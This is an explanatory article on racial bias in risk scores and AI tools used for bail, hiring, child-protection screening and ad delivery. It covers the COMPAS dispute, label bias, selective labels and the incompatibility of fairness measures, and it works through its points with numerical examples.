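# Racial and other bias in AI used for hiring, bail, child protection and advertising

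## What do these tools decide, and what counts as discrimination?

Many employers, bail courts, child-protection agencies and advertising platforms now use statistical or AI tools to sort large numbers of people quickly. An employer cuts a thousand applications to a dozen interviews. A judge has a few minutes to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A hotline worker decides whether a report of child neglect calls for a visit from an investigator. A platform chooses which of many ads to show a user. In each case, a tool turns recorded facts about a person into a score, a ranking or a choice.

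These tools were appealing partly because they seemed fairer. Recruiters, judges and caseworkers treat racial groups unequally, while a formula applies the same rule to everyone. But many of these formulas are derived from records those same people created. A racial gap in a tool's output therefore means little until it is compared with the gap people produce without the tool.

### Where a tool enters each decision

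American judges set bail soon after an arrest. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) reports that the hearing usually lasts a few minutes in New York City. The judge has the charge, the criminal record and a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist. Many other courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties elsewhere. In New Mexico, 12 of 13 judicial districts were using the tool by December 2025, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

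Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the PSA's nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any past sentence to incarceration. The points for these factors produce two scores from one to six, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for elevated risk of violence. Race, ethnicity and geography are not inputs, according to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The scores are advisory: courts write their own local tables for turning them into suggested release conditions, and a judge can depart from the table, which is known as an override.

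Child protection agencies use these tools to help decide which phone reports to investigate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, introduced the first automated risk model for this purpose, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it is used. A call screener reads the allegation and runs the tool, which uses linked county records to score, from 1 to 20, the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home if the agency investigates. The screener then recommends whether to investigate the report, or "screen it in", and a supervisor decides. For the highest scores, the default recommendation is to investigate, but the supervisor may override it. The county must investigate every report of abuse as state law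 defines it, so those reports bypass the score.

*AI and Inequality* (Kim, 2022) describes hiring as a funnel of sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, with predictive software available at every stage. Some products rank résumés, while others score facial expressions and speech in recorded interviews, or an applicant's behaviour in a video game. A recruiter may treat the result as one factor among several, but some tools reject applicants automatically, so a recruiter may never see their applications.

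Sourcing is also where hiring and advertising overlap, since people cannot apply for a job they never hear about. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and the platform's software then chooses which members of that audience see the ad. The software makes this second choice, called ad delivery, for each user without human involvement, and far too often for anyone to review.

### Checklists, learned models and language models

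The tools most courts use are less sophisticated than the word "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on criminal risk assessment and concluded that most instruments in use are old-fashioned statistical scores. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome. The results are rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose supplier discloses little about it, also seems to behave much like a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one use of advanced machine learning in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

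These checklists predict moderately well. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite covered six pretrial instruments and found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person who later commits misconduct has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

In a machine-learned model, software searches a large set of past cases for the weights, and often complicated combinations of factors, that best predict the outcome. Ad delivery works this way, as do many hiring products. Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict text, then adjust it in post-training so that it follows instructions and norms. A recruiter can give it a résumé and a job description and ask for a rating, even though nobody trained it on that employer's hires.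 It can be hard to say what such a rating measures.

Someone has to choose a model's target outcome, which is the recorded event it learns to predict. Kim points out that a tool for predicting reoffending could use arrests, charges or convictions as its target, and could count traffic violations or only violent felonies. A "good employee" is harder to define, because reliability, skill and teamwork are matters of degree that no personnel file records directly. None of these options is simply correct, and they favour different people.

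### Two meanings of discrimination

American law has two main concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a rule that is neutral as written but burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

The second idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone but shut out most Black employees. The Court held it unlawful, regardless of the company's motive, because having a diploma had little to do with how well people did the work. Under later decisions, even a useful requirement can be unlawful if another policy would serve the same purpose with less disparity. How far these doctrines apply to today's software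 is a separate legal question.

A score that leaves out race avoids the plainest form of disparate treatment, but it can still have a disparate impact because permitted inputs, such as arrest records, correlate with race. A decision-maker could defend the score by showing that it predicts something they may legitimately care about, but this defence looks weak for hiring tools. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, notes that vendors advertise bias audits but, to Narayanan's knowledge, have never allowed independent checks of whether their products predict job performance at all.

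### Why a gap is not yet discrimination

This example has 100 invented defendants, 50 in each of two groups. A tool gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for scores of 4 or above. We also assume we know how each defendant would behave after release, which no court knows.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would miss court or face a new arrest | 10 | 20 | 30 |
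| Of these, score 4 or above | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Would do neither | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Of these, score 4 or above | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Everyone with a score of 4 or above | 16 | 22 | 38 |

The target outcome is a missed court date or a new arrest. The base rate, the share of a group with that outcome, is 20 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. The threshold for flagging someone is 4. The false positive rate, the share of people without that outcome whom the tool flags, is 20 percent in both groups (8 of 40 in group A and 6 of 30 in group B). No statistic can determine where to set the threshold. Lowering it to 3 would flag more of the people who would miss court or be arrested again, but also more of those who would do neither.

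The tool flags 44 percent of group B and 32 percent of group A. In both groups, it flags 20 percent of the people who would stay out of trouble and 80 percent of those who would not, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different base rates.

If the tool flags 12 of the 30 well-behaved people in group B instead of 6, the raw gap doubles to 24 points. Part of that gap is now between people who would behave the same way but belong to different groups. Arnold and colleagues measure this part by averaging the gap among people who would not misbehave and the gap among people who would, weighting each gap by those people's share of the population. Here that gives 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0, or 14 points. The remaining 10 points reflect the difference in base rates.

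The original table has equal error rates, but a flag is less likely to be correct for people in group A. Half of those flagged in group A go on to have the outcome (8 of 16), against 73 percent in group B (16 of 22). The tool therefore lacks calibration, the property that people with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever their group. The dispute over COMPAS was largely about whether to prefer equal error rates or calibration.

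Arnold and colleagues stress that a difference in base rates of recorded misconduct may itself come from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. A gap of zero on their measure would indicate no discrimination in the bail decision itself, but police and prosecutors could still have discriminated earlier.

### How people decide

The best evidence on hiring by large American employers is a correspondence audit, an experiment that sends employers matched applications that differ only in a cue such as the name. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters submitted more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They sent each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Employers contacted about 24 percent of all applicants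 within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, or 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, this is direct evidence of disparate treatment.

Discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so men and women fared equally on average. Companies whose callbacks came from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. Kline and colleagues think the firms' own screening software is unlikely to explain the differences between firms, since the gaps varied little with which outside vendor ran a company's application site.

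Nobody can run such an audit in a bail court, because the defendant appears before the judge. Courts also learn how defendants behave only if judges release them, a problem called selective labels, so the first and third rows of the table are partly blank. Arnold and colleagues addressed this problem by using New York's judge rota and 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. The rota gives judges in the same court and shift roughly the same mix of defendants, so the cases of a judge who released everybody would show the true base rates. No judge did, so the researchers extrapolated from those who came close.

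New York judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. After adjustment for court and time, the gap was 6.8 points, and 4.2 points of it, close to two-thirds, remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Racial bias contributed to this remaining gap, as did statistical discrimination, in which judges draw on accurate group differences in risk. The more familiar method of controlling for charge and criminal record would have given a gap of 5.2 points, which is hard to interpret because it misses differences in risk that the records do not show and leaves out any discrimination that works through the record. These judges already had the six-item checklist, so their decisions are not a pure case of unaided judgment.

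In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2023), Baron, Doyle and colleagues applied the same approach to more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations in Michigan. Screeners there were 5 percentage points more likely to refer a call for investigation if it concerned a Black child than if it concerned a white child with the same potential for later maltreatment at home. Investigators then widened the difference. Over the whole process, calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points because placement is rare. Screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that disparity.

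Almost all of the placement gap arose among children who faced further maltreatment risk. In this group, 8.5 percent of calls about Black children led to foster care, compared with 4.5 percent of calls about white children. Baron and colleagues suggest that agencies may be leaving some white children in danger, and cite earlier Michigan research in which high-risk children of both races did better after placement. They define "potential for maltreatment" as a new investigation within six months. A weakness of this measure is that it depends on someone calling the hotline again and a screener acting on the call, but the results held under a range of other measures.

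Other researchers give more weight to poverty. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that it causes maltreatment, and several studies in which racial gaps in child-protection cases shrink or reverse when researchers control for income. Both accounts can be true, because the Michigan figures compare children at equal risk and the poverty research helps explain why risk differs.

In advertising, there is no obvious human decision to compare these tools with. Advertisers used to choose a newspaper, but nobody chose which of its readers would see the ad. The closest comparison is the audience the advertiser asked for.

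### Biased tools and biased people

If judges produce a 4.2-point gap between equally risky white and Black defendants, a tool with a 2-point gap would be biased but still an improvement, provided that judges followed it. A tool can also do worse than the judges. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained a model on the New York cases without using race, and set the threshold so that it recommended release as often as the judges granted it. The model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler score, modelled on a widely used bail tool, produced a 6.7-point gap. On this evidence, replacing New York's judges with either formula would have widened the gap. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also credit a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues with showing that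 a bail algorithm can reduce racial disparities and predict better than judges, so the effect on disparities depends on the tool's design and rules.

Simulations like these leave out the person who makes the final decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often conflate: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and what happens once a person has its advice. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the others, because a judge may ignore an accurate score or follow it for only some defendants. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions in Allegheny County before and after the tool was introduced. Before, screeners and supervisors screened in reports about Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports about white children. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points with the tool in use.

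## How can a model that is never told a person's race treat races differently?

Removing race from a model's inputs leaves others, such as postcode, criminal record and work history, that differ between racial groups. The outcome the model learns to predict may also differ between groups, and it is often a decision that a police officer, caseworker or recruiter made. Gaps in the records can also lead a model to treat groups differently, because it learns nothing from people whose outcomes nobody observed and little from groups with few members.

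### Predicting arrests instead of offences

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people behave identically. In each group, 200 people commit one offence during the year. Police patrol one group's neighbourhoods heavily, and 60 percent of offences there lead to an arrest. In the other group's neighbourhoods, 30 percent do.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
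| People with an arrest | 120 (12%) | 60 (6%) |

A model that predicts arrest accurately gives the heavily policed group an average score of 12 percent and the lightly policed group 6 percent, although the two groups behave the same way. Comparing the scores with later arrests would reveal no error. The problem is that arrest, the outcome the model predicts, depends on what police do as well as on what people do. Researchers call this label bias. It can also arise when a hiring model learns from an employer's past choices, as Amazon's abandoned recruiting model did, or when a child-protection score predicts removal from home, which officials decide.

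Measuring label bias in real tools is hard because nobody has a list of unrecorded crimes. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated this bias for four scores in use, including the PSA's scores for new arrests and new violent arrests. In records from Harris County, Texas, Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex, age band and arrest history, by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range.

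The researchers then used national surveys, which ask people about their own drug use and drunk driving or about crimes they have suffered, to estimate how often each kind of offence leads to arrest. They added simulated unrecorded offences to people's histories. When they matched people on this fuller history, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 percent. These estimates are rough because they depend on assumptions about who committed the unrecorded offences, and national surveys may not describe Harris County well. Even so, a fairness check based on arrest records may miss most of a gap.

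### How permitted inputs carry race

In the invented example, a model without data on where people lived or what records they had would score everyone at 9 percent. It can score the groups differently only if it has data like these that act as proxies for race.

For a points-based score, it is possible to calculate how much each proxy contributes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use this formula:

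gap in scores = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + Γ₃β₃ + …

Each Γ is the average difference in one input between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Each β is the weight the model gives that input. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely than equally risky white defendants to have a prior felony conviction, perhaps because of past policing, and a conviction adds 20 points to predicted risk. That difference alone would raise Black defendants' average score by 2 points.

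The researchers applied the formula to New York City defendants and 12 inputs common in bail tools. All 12 differed between equally risky Black and white defendants, though the evidence for one, a drug charge, was weak. Nearly all raised Black defendants' scores. Together they produced a gap of 2.5 percentage points, or about 8 percent. Differences in opposite directions are unlikely to cancel out by chance.

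Some proxies also make predictions worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a useless input can do harm when the target outcome is biased. Developers often include every input they have because they assume a useless one does no harm.

Two people, one from each group in the table, might each have three past arrests. Three arrests correspond to about five offences at the heavily policed area's 60 percent arrest rate, and about ten at the other area's 30 percent. The person from the heavily policed area has therefore probably offended less, and will probably offend less in future. But past conduct is only a rough guide, so the difference between them is likely to shrink. If the person from the heavily policed area goes on to commit six offences and the other person eight, they can expect 3.6 and 2.4 arrests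 respectively. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the person who commits fewer crimes.

In general, leaving out an input improves predictions of the real outcome if, among people who are alike on every other input, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the real one, or the reverse. The proof covers models that are linear in that input. Including neighbourhood helps if its effect on conduct is strong enough. More information also helps if the errors in the record are random and unrelated to the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this rule to 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, but they had to simulate later offending, so their results show how the choice of inputs depends on one's assumptions and cannot establish which assumption is right.

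Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' healthcare example is stronger evidence because it includes both the recorded outcome and something close to the real one. Health systems used a commercial tool that predicted spending to choose patients for extra care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick white patients, because unequal access to care kept Black patients' spending lower. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending, using a synthetic version of the patients' data. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

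### Outcomes that nobody observes

Selective labels cause a different problem, which remains even if the target outcome is the right one. Let Y* be 1 if a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest after release, and 0 otherwise. Let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, and 0 otherwise. The court observes only Y = D × Y*, which is 0 for everyone in jail. Developers therefore usually train on released defendants, which gives them E[Y* | X, D = 1], the average outcome among released people with file X. But they want E[Y* | X], the average among everyone with that file.

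These averages differ when judges notice things that the file leaves out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 40 of them would misbehave if released. A perceptive judge detains 30 people, including 20 of those 40. Of the 70 released, 20 misbehave, or 29 percent. Now take another 100 defendants who are just as risky and whose files differ from the first group's only in postcode. The judge reads this group no better than chance, so detaining 30 of them removes about 12 who would misbehave. That leaves about 28 of the 70 released, or 40 percent. A model trained on the released defendants would predict a higher risk for people from the second postcode.

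New York assigns judges by rota, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, which helps researchers estimate the missing outcomes. They can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extend the line to a release rate of 100 percent. Arnold and colleagues did this separately by race for 268 judges. Among released defendants, about 27 percent of white and 34 percent of Black defendants missed court or were arrested again. Extending the lines gives estimates of 34.6 percent for all white defendants and 43.6 percent for all Black defendants.

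This method rests on three assumptions:

- The rota is as good as random. The researchers checked that defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges.
- Judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release.
- The trend among lenient judges continues for the defendants whom even those judges detain.

Nobody can check the last assumption directly, but it is more plausible here than it might be elsewhere. Some judges release at least 85 percent of their defendants, so the line does not have to extend very far.

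### The New York bail algorithm

These estimates let Arnold and colleagues test their race-blind bail algorithm on defendants whose behaviour no court had observed. They had trained it on the charges and criminal histories of released defendants, and it recommended release for 73 percent of all defendants.

Their working paper reports that the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points, or 11 percent, more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. It attributes 77 percent of the total racial gap in recommendations to this difference. In the published version, the difference is 7.9 points, which is 76.0 percent of a total gap of 10.4 points. Other ways of extending the lines gave estimates of up to 8.6 points. The share was 73.6 percent for the researchers' simpler score, so the problem is not limited to complicated models.

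Nearly all of the discrimination occurred among defendants who would misbehave. The researchers estimate that 22.6 percent of white defendants and 21.3 percent of Black defendants would misbehave and also received a release recommendation. Dividing these figures by the base rates above shows that, among defendants who would misbehave, the algorithm recommended release for about 65 percent of white defendants but only 49 percent of Black defendants. Among people who would stay out of trouble, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so an auditor who compared only false positive rates could have missed the discrimination.

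Selective labels had little effect on this result. Measuring discrimination only among released defendants, without any correction, gave an estimate 1.2 points lower. In the 2024 follow-up, correcting the training data for missing outcomes cut the average squared prediction error by about 12.5 percent but barely changed the racial gap. I would not assume the same for hiring, where employers see the performance of only the few applicants they hire.

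The follow-up also shows how to remove the gap. A developer estimates how much each input differs between equally risky Black and white defendants, subtracts that difference, and fits the score to the adjusted inputs. This eliminated the gap in average scores with little loss of accuracy. But the developer has to use race to make the adjustment, which could lead to a claim of disparate treatment against the resulting score.

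### Small groups and feedback

A model can also misjudge a group because its training data includes too few of the group's members. If 10 percent of a group have some outcome, an estimate based on 5,000 members will usually be within 1 percentage point of the true rate, but one based on 50 can easily be off by 8. Zilka and colleagues had to smooth their estimates of arrest rates because the surveys had too few responses for some combinations of group and crime to give reliable rates. Fitting one set of weights to everyone also produces weights that suit the majority, even if an input means something different for a small group.

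A feedback loop begins when decisions based on a tool shape its next training data. Suppose a police department divides its patrols between the two areas in the earlier table in proportion to last year's arrests. The heavily policed area had twice as many arrests, so it gets twice the patrols. If arrests rise in proportion to patrols, it will have twice as many arrests again the next year and every year after that, although residents of both areas behave the same way. If the department instead sends three-quarters of its patrols to the area with more arrests, the arrest rates become 13.5 and 4.5 percent, and the difference grows from twofold to threefold. Zilka and colleagues cite several studies of such loops in predictive policing, in which software suggests where to patrol.

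In bail, the feedback loop hides mistakes. If judges detain everyone with a high score, nobody finds out which of those people would have behaved well if released. The data can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a developer who counted detained defendants as having stayed out of trouble would make a heavily detained group look safer than it is. Either way, the model's predictions change only if someone retrains it. A checklist with fixed weights avoids the retraining part of the loop, but its inputs still include convictions and jail sentences from earlier court decisions.

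### Real differences and recorded ones

Some differences in the records reflect real differences in people's circumstances and conduct. Poverty, for example, may raise the risk of both crime and child neglect. A model that picks up such a difference may be predicting accurately, and if so, lowering one group's scores to match another's would hide real risk.

Arrest records alone cannot show how much of a gap in arrest rates reflects a difference in offending. The 12 and 6 percent arrest rates in the table would be the same if 30 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other had offended, and police made arrests for 40 percent of offences in both groups. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, distinguish different involvement in crime from different enforcement. They propose varying the assumed amount of label bias to see how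 much a finding about fairness depends on it.

Separating the two explanations requires a measure of conduct that does not depend on whom police arrest, such as self-reports or surveys of victims. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe studies that used other measures. One used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and another used the movement of mobile phones to compare actual speeding with speeding tickets. Both found that enforcement varied in ways that conduct did not explain.

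The pattern is different for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) covers almost 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36 versus 19 percent) and small for murder (73 versus 67 percent).

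Much of the gap came from where the offences took place. In Memphis, 89 percent of offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26 percent of the assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57 percent of offenders were Black, and 54 percent of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Their data exclude unreported crimes.

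A score trained on arrests for violence might therefore understate the risk from Black offenders relative to white ones. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, so a score trained on those arrests would overstate the relative risk from Black offenders. A score that predicts any new arrest mixes both biases.

The New York estimates have the same weakness, because "misconduct" there includes new arrests. Missed court dates depend less on police discretion, and Arnold and colleagues report that their finding about human judges held under other definitions of misconduct. When measuring everyone's conduct would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it in a smaller sample. Even a sample too small to train a model can show which inputs help predict what people do.

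## Was the COMPAS risk score biased against Black defendants?

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The software, used across the United States, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same records and had their main figures right, but they disagreed about which figures show bias. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both sides' standards when one group is rearrested at a higher rate than the other.

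### The Broward County figures

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* began with the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 records and found errors in about 4 percent. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people and counted a new arrest within that period as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

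Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores alike, as a flag. These are the results for Black and white defendants, with some shares calculated from ProPublica's counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
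| Flagged, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among people not flagged | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case on false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Northpointe cited precision, the share of flagged defendants who did reoffend, which was similar for both groups. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its current name, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

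In its critique, Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. With only high scores counted, the false positive rates were 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The ratio between the two rates is larger than when medium scores are included, but the gap in percentage points is smaller.

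ProPublica had a weaker answer to the charge that it had ignored base rates. It cited a regression in which Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same prior record, type of charge and later arrest outcome. But two people who were not arrested again may have had very different chances of being arrested, so matching people on the outcome does not match them on risk. The regression may also leave out some of the inputs to COMPAS, whose exact formula is a trade secret. The company equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items researchers had taken for inputs are not used to calculate the risk score.

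ProPublica also wrote that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. But its own table shows that 59 percent of these white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants. A higher score did raise the odds of a new arrest more for white defendants (2.2 times, against 1.6 for Black defendants), but their odds were lower to begin with.

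### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the disputed figures are connected. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the precision of a flag, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

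FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 100 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
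| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The same share of the people the tool flags reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher reoffending rate.

The formula also gives a rough measure of how much base rates mattered in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the Black base rate would still have produced a false positive rate of 38 percent, against 23 percent for white defendants. The actual false positive rate for Black defendants was higher, at 45 percent, because COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders and wrongly flagged more Black defendants in doing so.

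Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without choosing a threshold. They required calibration and two kinds of balance. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not reoffend.

A short calculation shows the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, the share who reoffend, and let x and y be the average scores, as probabilities, of those who reoffend and those who don't. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, their base rates must be the same too.

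The two exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates and when the score predicts perfectly. At a single threshold, the second exception requires only that everyone flagged as high risk goes on to reoffend, because both groups then have a false positive rate of zero. COMPAS was far from perfect. It ranked pairs of defendants correctly less than two-thirds of the time, with almost the same accuracy for Black and white defendants.

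These proofs rule out exact equality on every measure, but they do not make a gap as large as Broward's inevitable. Chouldechova calculated that letting precision differ by even 5 percentage points between groups allows a wide range of possible error rates. If precision had to be equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, instead of 28 percent, to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one.

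### Which measure shows bias?

A risk score is calibrated if Black and white defendants with the same score are rearrested at similar rates. If Black defendants with a score of 7 were rearrested far less often than white defendants with a 7, a judge relying on the score would be detaining them on a false premise. Chouldechova found COMPAS approximately calibrated, and notes that designers of educational and psychological tests have long used calibration as their standard of fairness. Courts often cannot tell whether other tools are calibrated because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, very few validation studies publish calibration figures.

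A bad score can still easily be calibrated. A tool could ignore people's records and assign everyone in a neighbourhood the local average arrest rate. Its scores would be calibrated, but it would rate low-risk residents of a high-arrest area as dangerous. Calibration against arrests also does not correct bias in who gets arrested.

The argument for equal error rates is based on how a high-risk flag affects people. If a flag adds 30 days in jail, Chouldechova shows that the average difference in jail time between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is 30 days multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward figures, Black defendants in this group would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants. Among people who do reoffend, Black defendants would spend 5.9 more days in jail, because COMPAS missed fewer of them. If a high score brought help instead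 of jail, white defendants would be worse off.

Chouldechova found that the gap persisted among people with few prior offences, including those facing only misdemeanour charges, so serious criminal records do not fully explain it. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants' odds of being flagged were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and still 1.7 times after adjusting for age, sex, prior record and charge.

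Critics object that false positive rates can differ between groups even when a tool treats everyone with the same risk identically. For example, a tool might flag every defendant with a 60 percent chance of reoffending and none of the rest, who all have a 20 percent chance. If 30 of the 100 people in one group are at the higher risk, and 70 of the 100 in another, the false positive rate would be 18 percent in the first group and 54 percent in the second.

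A group's false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. If police brought in another 52 people from the second group who posed no risk, and the tool did not flag them, that group's rate would halve to 27 percent, but nobody already in the group would be better off.

This objection is a good reason not to treat a gap in false positive rates as proof of a defective score, but people who would have stayed out of trouble still bear the burden of being flagged. The measure that Arnold and colleagues applied to New York's judges counts that burden because it compares people with the same later conduct and includes gaps that arise from accurate group differences in risk. By this measure, about 21 points of the 24-point gap in flag rates in the Broward table remain when people with the same recorded outcome are compared.

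COMPAS did not generally overstate Black defendants' chances of a new arrest compared with white defendants'. Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants among both the flagged and the unflagged. But among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants much more often than white defendants, and calibration does not answer that complaint. How much of this difference is justified depends partly on whether arrests reflect offending. Chouldechova points out that police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in the national figures she used, so some people with no new arrest had probably reoffended.

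### Following defendants over time

In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), Han, Greenewald and Shah tested Northpointe's claim more closely. They followed 8,690 Broward defendants from release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason or the end of the data. They checked whether Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS category were rearrested at the same pace.

The researchers shuffled the race labels within each risk category 2,000 times and compared the largest gap at any point in the follow-up with the largest real gap. If race made no difference within a category, the shuffles should match the real gap fairly often. In the low-risk category, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one. The medium and high categories showed no clear difference, but the high category had only 396 white defendants, so the test could have missed a modest gap there.

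Black defendants labelled low risk had new arrests at a higher rate than white defendants with the same label, by up to 6.5 percentage points. The gap became detectable after about nine months, though it may have begun earlier, when there were too few arrests to show it. It remained when the researchers compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale, and when they moved a random tenth of Black defendants out of the low category and a tenth of medium-risk white defendants into it. After adjustment for other demographic and charge characteristics, Black defendants in the low category had new arrests at 1.25 times the rate of white defendants.

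A low score therefore meant slightly different things for the two groups, and the error was in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica's headline suggests. Han and colleagues think unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the difference, and they also mention differences in policing.

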